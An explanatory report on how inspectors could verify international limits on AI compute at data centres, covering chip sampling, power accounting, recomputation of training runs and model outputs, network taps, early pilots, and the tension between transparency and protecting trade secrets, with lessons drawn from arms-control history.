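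The H100 already has a key of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure against the most capable states. Someone who extracted the key could make another device pass for the original. Scher and Thiergart rate secure chip identity as highly feasible too, but expect it to take one to three years and possibly require new or modified chips. The test also depends on an honest manufacturer. Visitors may not trust the manufacturer's records if it is based in the host's country, and Scher and Thiergart expect that some states would try to plant weaknesses during production.

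Visitors could also time the chips on a standard calculation. At peak speed, a server with eight of the declared chips would perform 8 × 10^17 operations in 100 seconds. In practice it would achieve only part of that, but a server full of falsely labelled old chips would be several times slower still. The test would expose a crude substitution without any secret keys, although the host would have to let visitors choose a program to run on its machines.

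After checking a rack, the visitors can seal it, and if the seal is still intact at the next visit, the next team can skip what has already been examined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, and by Baker's figures its inspectors verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Data centres are less convenient to seal than nuclear stores, because technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts. The host would need to log each opening and keep the old parts for the visitors to see. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident measures, including seals, packaging and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. The longer times presumably apply to versions that have to be built into new chips.

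### How many servers to open

Call a server misdeclared if it is missing or does not contain the chips on the list. If a fraction f of the servers are misdeclared and the visitors check n servers at random, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the servers are misdeclared, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a correctly declared one, so the probability that all n checks miss the problem is (1 − f)ⁿ. Baker uses the same formula, rearranged to give the number of checks, and credits an earlier version to the researcher Yonadav Shavit. About 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misdeclared server if 1 per cent are misdeclared, and 59 checks are enough if 5 per cent are.

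| Share of servers misdeclared | Chips involved | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Compute those chips could supply in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 300 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 32% | 32,000 | 8 | 10^26 FLOP |

Visitors could probably detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample of servers. To move enough chips elsewhere for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, a host would have to remove about a third of the site's chips, and eight random checks would probably reveal this. If the host spread the run over a year, it would need to take only about 8,000 chips, and visitors would then need 37 checks. A team that checks 300 servers does far more than either case requires.

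These results depend on several assumptions, and a host would have reasons to undermine each of them. The formula requires that every server on the site is equally likely to be selected. Suppose the host has put all 125 misdeclared servers in one of ten equal halls, and the visitors may enter any two. However many servers they open, their chance of detection is at most 20 per cent, because they see only two of the ten halls. They should draw servers from the whole list and go to whichever halls the draw requires.

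The formula also assumes that the visitors can recognise a misdeclared server. If they miss a good forgery half the time, they need about 600 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent discrepancy. And the formula assumes that the host cannot correct a discrepancy after learning which server the visitors have chosen but before showing it to them.

A smaller inaccuracy is that the formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed. It treats the draws as independent, as if the visitors might check the same server twice. In practice they wouldn't, so in the 1 per cent case they need about 295 checks instead of 300.

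In a reciprocal agreement, it matters whether the two sides are worried about a percentage of chips or an absolute number. A rule of 300 checks per site gives nearly the same chance of finding a 1 per cent discrepancy at a site of 12,500 servers as at one of 125,000. But 1 per cent is 1,000 chips at the smaller site and 10,000 at the larger. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips at the larger site with the same probability, visitors would need about 3,000 checks. Requiring the same number of checks at every site would therefore favour a party with a few very large sites.

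### Power and cooling

Randomly checking chips from the list can't reveal a locked room full of chips that the host never declared, but the site's electricity use might. In a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, visitors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare the result with what the site actually uses.

To do this, visitors need a ratio of power to chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus needs about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That figure includes each chip's share of the power used by other server parts, network switches, cooling and power conversion. At that ratio, the example site should need about 150 megawatts at full load.

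The Colossus ratio is uncertain because Pilz and colleagues describe the 300 megawatts as an estimate. Where an operator has not reported its power use, they calculate it from the number and type of chips, so using such a figure to check a chip count risks circular reasoning. Scher and Thiergart, working from NVIDIA's data sheet for an eight-chip server, calculate about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which is 20 megawatts less than the Colossus ratio implies. That difference is as much power as 13,000 chips would use. A 15 per cent allowance for cooling and other overheads would roughly account for it, but visitors would not know the right allowance for a particular building in advance.

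Visitors could get a better ratio of power to chips by measuring it at the site. They might count every server in one hall, ask the host to run them all at full load for an hour, and read the meter on that hall's supply. If the building had ten equal halls, they would expect each to draw roughly 15 megawatts. An undeclared room with 10,000 working chips would then add about 15 megawatts to the building's total, enough to be noticeable. Measuring the whole building at once would be a mistake because the baseline would include any hidden chips that were running.

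If the site draws more power than all its declared equipment could use, something undeclared is probably running. A reading below that maximum is harder to interpret, because some chips may be missing or the host may not be using them much. Visitors would also miss hidden chips if the host switched them off during the visit, or powered them from a generator or a cable that the visitors hadn't found.

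Cooling gives a partly independent measure of power use, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. The heat that water carries away equals its mass flow times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. To remove 150 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, the site would have to pump about 3.6 cubic metres a second. Visitors could measure the flow and temperatures with their own instruments on the outside of the pipes, so they would not have to rely on the host's electricity meter.

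A mixture of chip generations makes all of this harder, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Summit, an American government supercomputer that led the field in 2019, had 27,648 chips of an older model and needed 13 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is about half a kilowatt per chip, a third of the Colossus figure. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example were of this older kind. The expected load would be

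80,000 × 1.5 kW + 20,000 × 0.5 kW = 130 MW

The host could replace 15,000 of the old chips with 5,000 undeclared new ones, and the meter would still read 130 megawatts even though the site's computing capacity had increased. Checking for randomly chosen chips from the declared list would easily catch this swap. With 15 per cent of the declared chips gone, 19 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

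Power is an even poorer guide to computing capacity when the visitors don't know which chips are in the building. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI systems performed about 1.34 times as many operations per watt each year. By that trend, 150 megawatts of equipment three years older than the declared chips would do less than half as much work. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to detect only large violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims only that power, heat and network traffic can provide "some clues about operations".

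### What the inspections would cost

In 2023 Baker estimated that the direct costs of inspecting AI data centres would be lower than those of nuclear safeguards or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as high. He calls the calculations back-of-the-envelope and warns against treating them as robust predictions. They start with the number of inspections, which for the IAEA was about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Various sources estimated that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres. Baker presumed that far fewer of those held cutting-edge AI chips, so even several visits a year to each would have been manageable.

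There are more AI sites now, though nobody seems to have a complete count. Pilz and colleagues confirmed 389 AI supercomputers that began operating between January 2019 and March 2025, and estimate that their full dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If the missing systems were of similar size, the total would be between about 1,900 and 3,900, and visiting each once a year would take about as many inspections as the IAEA conducts annually. That total is probably too high for the sites that matter, because Pilz and colleagues included any system with at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it opened, and many of the early ones would now be too small to qualify. However, companies have kept building since March 2025.

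Baker also compared how much inspections disrupt nuclear plants and AI sites. He assumed that an average nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, and that examining one AI chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. If each of the 300 server checks at the example site counts as one examination, the site would lose 30,000 chip-days. That is nearly a third of its daily output but less than 0.1 per cent of its annual output, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the nuclear plant. The loss might be greater if the visitors interrupted a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to work together.

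Baker estimated that AI inspections would cost 0.006 per cent of world output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. For the AI figure, he made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI chips produce the entire world economy, so the true cost should be much lower.

The work also looks manageable. Checking 300 servers at 15 minutes each would take one pair of visitors 75 hours, or three pairs about three working days. The walk through the building, the rack count and the power readings might bring the visit to a week. By comparison, a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can take ten IAEA inspectors one to two weeks.

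If the United States and China exchanged visits to all their declared sites, however, the Chinese teams would have roughly five times as much computing capacity to check as the American teams. Pilz and colleagues place about 75 per cent of the capacity in their dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

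## Can a visit show what the chips were used for?

Suppose two halls at the example site each hold 10,000 of the same chips. The host is training a new model in one hall and using a model it released last year to answer customers' questions in the other. Visitors find the right serial numbers in both halls, and both can draw about 15 megawatts, so neither check shows which hall is being used for training. Visitors may also be unable to tell two training runs apart by looking. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

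### Records, cables and interviews

A data centre's scheduling software assigns jobs to chips and logs when each job starts and stops. Visitors could add up the logged hours and compare them with the hours available. Over 90 days, the example site's 100,000 chips have 216 million chip-hours available. If 10 per cent of those are missing from the log, that is equivalent to 10,000 chips running for the whole period. Visitors could also check the log against electricity bills and repair records, which might show, for example, that a rack logged as training a model was switched off for repairs all that week.

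The network layout indicates whether the chips could work together on a large training run, which needs fast links between them. But technicians can move cables, and Shavit leaves open how visitors could find out how a host had previously connected its chips.

Visitors can also interview staff. They could, for example, ask six engineers separately which jobs they looked after in April, then compare the answers with the log. Baker and colleagues list interviews as one of six largely independent ways to verify compliance, along with whistleblower programmes, national intelligence, security features in the chips, network taps and sensors. Interviews need no new technology, but they are less useful if the people involved in a violation can lie well.

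A host could fake all of this evidence. It controls the scheduling software, so it can rename a training job or delete it from the log. It can also rewire a hall, coach its engineers and use every chip to serve customers on the day of the visit. Cross-checking is still worth the visitors' time, because making a false log agree with the bills, the repair records and six interviews takes more work than editing one file. A government working with the company could probably still make them agree.

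### Declared use, unaccounted use and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues break the problem into parts. For the uses a host declares, visitors need to know whether the host produced its models and outputs as it claims, and whether these have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. Visitors also need to know whether the declaration accounts for everything the known data centres did, and whether the host has hidden ones. A host that wants to cheat will probably do so where it is least likely to be caught, so even a very good check on declared training runs is not much use if nobody knows what the same chips were doing the rest of the time.

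Researchers have proposed technical checks to verify the declared use of chips and detect use that is unaccounted for at known sites. None of the checks described below can find a hidden site.

Most of them use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate its hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. A host can therefore keep a file private and hand over only its hash, which prevents the host from substituting another file later.

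### Rerunning part of a training run

As a model trains, its weights keep changing. Each chip holds a portion of them, called a shard, which may contain billions of numbers. The training data, the settings and the random starting point almost completely determine the weights, so a shard can serve as a fingerprint of the run that produced it. Shavit proposes to use it like this:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip, saves a copy of its shard in the host's storage and records a hash of the copy.
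2. For every training run, the host keeps a transcript with the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals.
3. Visitors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the host has to produce a transcript of the run that the shard came from.
5. On a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, the parties load one of the checkpoints, repeat the next k training steps and compare the result with the following checkpoint.

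If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ is the recomputed one, the transcript passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ε is a small allowance for numerical differences. The parties repeat this for a few other segments. They can then run programs on the cluster to check how much compute the run used, what data went into it and how the finished model performs on tests, without the visitors reading the transcript themselves.

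Visitors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a host with 100,000 chips secretly uses about 4,000 of them at full speed for a year, which is enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A randomly chosen chip has a 4 per cent chance of having taken part, and a chip that did has a 95 per cent chance of having saved a snapshot in the previous 30 days. Each check has about a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence, and by Shavit's calculation 60 checks over the year give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP with the same probability would take about 770 checks. These numbers apply to runs that reach twice the forbidden size, because a snapshot saved before the run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

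The main weakness is that a host might forge a transcript. For example, it could claim that no training had happened yet and that a shard contains only the random numbers training starts from. Requiring hosts to generate those numbers with a known program and a short seed would prevent this. More sophisticated forgeries are harder to rule out. Researchers have already defeated an earlier method that checked training by rerunning segments of it, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. A host could also hand over a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to kinds of reinforcement learning that generate their training data during the run.

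The method also needs chips with suitable logging software. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. He expects that a host with unlimited physical access could defeat the logging, and his method relies on visitors to find the damage afterwards. Because people also use these chips for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, he would at first exempt some of them from logging.

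### Rerunning answers to users

A host might instead claim that a hall served only one particular model to customers. To test this, visitors could have a trusted computer rerun a random sample of the conversations. But the same model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round their results as they go, so adding numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the type of chip and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same system produced 80 different answers, even though the system always chose the most likely next word.

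Their method makes the rounding differences small enough to tolerate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, adds some random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + T × noise

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. If the host records the seed that generated the noise, the checker can reproduce the noise exactly. The checker then runs the recorded conversation through its own copy of the model and measures how far each recorded token's total falls below the total of the token that copy would have picked. Most gaps are zero, and rounding produces a few small ones. A different model or setting produces more nonzero gaps or larger ones.

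Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model, some honest but running on different chips or software, and others with a deliberate change. Between honest runs, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched. One deliberate change was to store the weights with only four bits each, which reduces the chip time a model needs. A sample of 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, was enough to separate these compressed models from honest ones almost perfectly. This matters for an AI agreement because a host could answer customers with a compressed model and use the chip time it saved for undeclared work.

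The standard version of the test was worse at detecting small changes when the checker had to accept results from several types of chip. With the largest of the three models, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. This problem went away when the checker used the same type of chip and software as the host. The check also takes less computing time than the original work, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

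These results are encouraging, but the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiments did not cover training. Even a perfect version of the method would show only that the declared model produced the sampled answers. If those answers took 60 per cent of the hall's computing time, visitors would still have to find out what the chips were used for during the other 40 per cent.

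### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Each packet would pass through a gateway device, which would hash its contents and send only the hash to the visitors' side, while the host kept the contents. Weeks later, the visitors could choose some of the hashes and require the host to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared work and check whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs.

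The design is meant to avoid any chip that both sides would have to trust. A passive splitter, which diverts some of the light in an optical fibre, lets the host watch the stream of hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. A cheating host might hide messages in the timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers, so the gateway changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that neither side controls.

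These taps are meant to make it very hard to get the results of a hidden training run out of the building, but they don't directly stop the run. A one-terabyte model file would take a little over two hours to leave through an open link of one gigabit per second, but about three months through a hidden channel of one megabit per second. The host could also carry the file out on a disk or lay another cable, so the design assumes that someone is guarding the building. Taps on the links between chips could record the work more directly, but *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) describes the use of optical splitters there as an unresolved question.

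Nobody has reported building the full gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Some of the parts are already on sale, including optical splitters and the fast programmable taps that stock exchanges use.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of the hashing on a link of 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed between racks in a modern AI data centre. An ordinary 32-core server could hash the traffic as fast as it arrived if the frames were 1,500 bytes or larger. It could not keep up with the smallest frames, which can arrive at 595 million a second on such a link, and a cheating host might deliberately send small frames. A specialised network processor managed only about 162 gigabits per second. Using ordinary servers would mean adding one to every tapped link.

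Storage could be a problem too. At full load, a link of this speed carries about 50 gigabytes a second, or 4.3 petabytes a day, and the host has to keep the data for as long as it wants to be able to prove what it did.

### Power traces and memory wipes

A power trace is a continuous record of how much electricity the chips use, unlike the single reading visitors might take on the day. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. It tends to be less regular when the chips are answering customers' questions, because the questions arrive less evenly. A trace may therefore suggest what kind of work the chips were doing, though a host could disguise the pattern by running pointless calculations.

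Baker and colleagues also describe using power readings to check for undeclared computation. Visitors first confirm the declared jobs by rerunning samples, then add up the computation those jobs needed and compare it with the total implied by the power readings. This depends on knowing how efficiently each job ran. If a host claims 30 per cent utilisation for a job that actually achieved 40, the job finishes in three-quarters of the declared time, and the host can use the rest for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency as a problem researchers still have to solve.

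At a large site, a small error in the accounts could hide a large run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example site could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the accounts were consistently 10 per cent out, they could hide a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Memory wipes guard against chips that already hold a secret model or data. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The visitors' equipment could send it 80 gigabytes of random data, which no program can compress, and then request the contents of randomly chosen positions. To keep one gigabyte of its own data, the host would have to discard one gigabyte of the random data. Each request would have a 1 in 80 chance of landing on discarded data, so about 240 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the host. The chip must be disconnected during the test so that it can't fetch answers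 from elsewhere, and the visitors would also have to wipe the server's disks and other memory.

A wipe by itself shows only that the memory held nothing else at that moment. If taps then record everything that comes in, the chips can work only on recorded data. Amodo lists memory wipes among its current projects but has not reported a working system.

### The pilots

The field is still small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop attended by about 40 people. They mostly agreed on a basic plan in which the host declares its workloads and the visiting side checks them with a separate secure cluster and devices added to the data centre. In May 2026, a broader workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

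Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which two companies are combining network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. In principle, the taps would record the traffic, and DiFR would let a checker rerun samples of it despite the rounding differences. Amodo's account, from the summer of 2026, gives no results.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is putting more emphasis on adversarial testing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute, where the company is adding instruments to two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. A computer inside the cluster checks the host's signed list of jobs against power and network readings. Unlike Cankaya and colleagues' design,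 Lucid's does not keep the full traffic. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately.

The institute's specialists will attack the system, and Lucid won't see their plan in advance. They will try to forge the chips' credentials, falsify power readings and send data out through hidden channels. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power with an error of no more than 10 per cent and detecting when someone moves the chips without permission. The project is due to last 18 months, and the partners have committed to publishing failures as well as successes. Lucid's account, also from the summer of 2026, contains no results.

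If the system survives those attacks, the result will be more persuasive than a demonstration the company designed for itself, but it will apply to only 16 chips. Lucid acknowledges that scaling to 100,000 is unsolved and calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also reports Amodo's assessment that, in the wider field, the security of recomputation servers, the correct installation of taps and the physical protection of equipment are not on track.

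### What the visitors would do

For most of these checks, the equipment or records have to exist before the activity that visitors want to know about.

| Check | Claim it tests | What the parties must install | What the host must provide | State of development, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts | A training run used the declared data, settings and compute | Logging software on the chips and a trusted cluster | Hashes, then the transcript inside the trusted cluster | Design only, with forgery unsolved |
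| Recomputed answers | The declared model produced the sampled outputs | A trusted cluster with a copy of the model | Conversations, random seeds and the model, inside that cluster | Tested on small models, no pilot results |
| Network taps | No results of undeclared work left through the tapped links | Gateways on all outside links, and guards or cameras | Hashes as traffic passes, and stored data on request | Hashing tested, full gateway not built |
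| Power traces | Declared jobs account for the chips' activity | Meters on servers or halls | Power readings and details of the jobs | In a pilot, no results |
| Memory wipes | The memory holds no undeclared model or data | Equipment to fill and question the memory | Access to the memory and a break in normal work | In development, no results |

If the two sides adopted these methods, the visitors' main job would be to install instruments and make sure they keep working. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches how rival states might divide the work. On a first visit, engineers would trace every external cable from the wall to the chips, fit the taps and meters, and seal them. Guards, cameras and sensors would then monitor the building, the cabling and anyone who touched the equipment. Later visitors would open a random sample of the devices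 to check the wiring and seals, and confirm that the sensors still work.

In Cankaya's draft, each side relies only on processors it made at home, because inspecting a foreign chip is not enough to make it trustworthy. An American team visiting a Chinese data centre would therefore bring American devices, and vice versa. The host would want to examine whatever its visitors brought, because a tap could also be used for spying.

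Visitors would also have to investigate discrepancies. A hash might fail to match because the host had cheated, or because of a faulty component or a software error. If visitors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon break down, but accepting every excuse would let a host cheat. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance how the host will disclose more information until they find the cause.

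Shavit suggests that companies could already work with non-profit organisations and government bodies to practise inspecting chips. A host that didn't want visitors in its data centre could remove the selected servers' storage and send the servers to a neutral site.

Without this preparation, a visit depends heavily on interviews, documents and intelligence. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance soon, but that the chip-based and external devices will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Visitors who install taps and meters in October can begin checking the host's account of that month, but they will have little new evidence about what the chips did the previous spring.

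## Can a host admit visitors without exposing trade secrets and model weights?

Visitors who only count chips learn little that an AI developer needs to keep secret. Checking what the chips did requires job records, users' conversations and sometimes the model itself, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. The host also has to plan for spies among the visitors, since intelligence agents travelled with both delegations in the Joint Verification Experiment.

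### What a host could lose

The most serious loss would be the model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Weights are also much easier to steal than the missiles that arms inspectors examine, since a one-terabyte file fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket.

Nobody can read model weights by looking at a server. A thief would have to log in, attach a device or remove a drive, and developers already try to prevent all three. Their defences may not be good enough for visitors from a rival state. RAND has set out five security levels, and a company at the third can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company had reached that level in September 2024. Only the top two levels protect against states.

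Training methods are the choices that make one developer's model better than another's for the same amount of computation, such as how to mix and order the training data. Most exist only in code and in engineers' heads. They can leak faster than weights because an engineer could reveal a useful one in a single sentence of an interview.

| What the host wants to protect | What visitors could learn on a walk | What they could learn from systems, records or staff |
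|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost nothing, though someone could plant a device | The complete model |
| Training methods | Notes on whiteboards and screens | Code, data, settings and the order of experiments |
| Cluster design | Chip types, rack spacing, cooling and cabling | Network settings, failure rates and utilisation |
| Customers' data | Customers' names on cages and labels | Conversations, files and patterns of use |
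| Security arrangements | Guards, cameras, locks and entrances | Passwords, alarm settings and monitoring software |

A host can protect most of the items in the middle column by covering them and planning the visitors' route. Those in the right-hand column are harder to protect, because visitors need the same systems and records to check how the host used its chips.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

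Agreements to limit weapons are rare, even though they could save rivals a great deal of money and inspectors with enough access could catch almost any cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors also learn other things. A visitor who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

Their model has a host that might secretly arm and a visitor that might respond by attacking or by arming too. The visitor's chance of detecting cheating has to be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is

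[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that the visitor detects an attempt to cheat in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is the host's gain from success, compared with its position after punishment. S is the value the deal creates compared with its collapse, and the visitor could offer the host all of it as a reward for compliance. The left side is what the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

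With made-up values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the visitor needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If G, the prize for successful cheating, doubles to 80, the required chance rises to 67 per cent, and the host has to grant much more access.

Safety also limits how much access the host can grant. The more the visitor sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is both enough to deter cheating and safe for the host, and sometimes no level is. But if visitors learned nothing useful except whether the host was complying, some level would always work, and detection would never need to be certain. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the main results to the case where both sides can arm, which is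 closer to an exchange of visits.

Their clearest example of a severe trade-off is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff in the office that had hidden his weapons programmes, which was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

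The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The later American proposal gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that both governments signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

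Secrecy may explain less than the theory suggests. Van der Vink and Paine's history of nuclear test limits describes officials who cited verification problems to avoid a limit they didn't want, and a government could cite its secrets in the same way. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that it is hard to prove compliance without helping spies, but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. Outsiders can't easily tell a host that fears espionage from one that doesn't want an agreement.

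### Chips on the market and methods that are not

Letting visitors inspect AI chips seems to expose few secrets. NVIDIA sells the same chips to many customers and publishes their main specifications, so a visitor who reads a serial number off an H100 learns very little about how to make one. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites that house few other secrets, and many commercial data centres fit that description.

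A chip count can still be sensitive. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they would show how small its stocks of war material had become. An AI developer might have fewer chips than its investors or rivals believe. A Chinese host might have chips that reached it in breach of American export controls. An American team reading serial numbers would then be collecting evidence for the government that enforces those controls. The two sides could agree not to use visit records for that purpose, though the host would have to trust the visitors to keep that promise.

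The risk would also grow if armed forces and intelligence agencies moved secret work into the same buildings. Harack and colleagues assume this will happen and that agreements may have to cover such work. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

Training methods are a harder case. If visitors learned a technique that let them train an equally good model with half the computation, their 100,000 chips could do as much training as 200,000 did before. A host could reasonably decide that no agreement was worth that risk.

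Whether visitors need to see a host's training methods depends on what the agreement forbids. To enforce a compute threshold, they have to establish how many operations a training run used, which a host can in principle prove without explaining how the training worked. Under a ban on a particular training technique, the host would have to show which techniques it did use, and it is difficult to see how it could do that without revealing its trade secrets. On this reasoning, limits on chips or computation are much easier to combine with secrecy than rules about methods.

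Companies and governments may also judge the same risk differently. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure hurts the host because the visitor might abandon the deal and use what it learned. But a company whose competitor learns a trade secret loses business even if the agreement holds. A government might therefore promise visits that its own companies do not want, as happened in the 1990s when Russian inspectors visited American drug plants.

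### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no provision for inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited them to visit Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian network that had employed Pasechnik.

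A joint team visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. The long negotiations over terms had given the Soviet side time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of plague laboratories and test chambers. At another, they said milling machines were for grinding salt. The Soviet government asked for visits in return, and its team toured four American sites that December.

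In September 1992 the three governments formalised the visits in a joint statement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of proprietary information. Rules agreed the following May limited recording and sampling, and introduced managed access. In October 1993 and January 1994, American and British teams visited three new Russian sites and returned to one they had seen in 1991. At all three new sites they found signs of the old programme, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and chambers for testing aerosols. But the agreement defined a site by its legal owner, so the teams could not fully explore adjoining buildings owned by other organisations.

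Russia's return visits in February 1994 included two Pfizer plants, in Indiana and Connecticut, which each received 48 hours' notice. The US government had equipped the Indiana site to produce anthrax during the Second World War, and the Russians found derelict equipment from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. A month later a Russian team visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Advisers from two ministries helped the company prepare, and it answered the Russians' questions without difficulty.

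A British inspector who took part in all the visits thought they probably hadn't compromised Pfizer's commercial interests, but the visits alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry for years.

The process broke down because Russia would not give a full account of the old programme or open its military biological sites, and because Western leaders turned their attention to other disputes with Moscow, not because of the visits to private companies. The Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and got no answer.

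Reciprocity kept the exchange going and probably helped persuade Soviet institute directors to admit visitors, but it also let Moscow shift attention from its own violations to Western sites. Managed access did not work well. The visitors already had good evidence that their hosts were lying, so each locked door made them more suspicious, whatever was behind it.

Pfizer's experience mattered again in 2001. Negotiators had spent years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept visits to some of them. That July the United States rejected the draft and refused to keep negotiating on it. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that few states had expected it to reject both the text and the format of the talks. The chief American negotiator said the protocol would put national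 security and confidential business information at risk. The British inspector likewise counted the reaction of Pfizer and the industry's trade association among the causes.

Industry secrecy was probably not the whole explanation. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the US government had been running three secret biological defence projects, one of which involved building and testing a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet. Critics suspected that the government wanted to keep inspectors away from this work.

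### Inspections in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have accepted inspectors since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits private plants to check that they are not making weapons. It has carried out at least 3,000 of these industry inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 a year. It planned 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants that make organic chemicals not on the treaty's lists.

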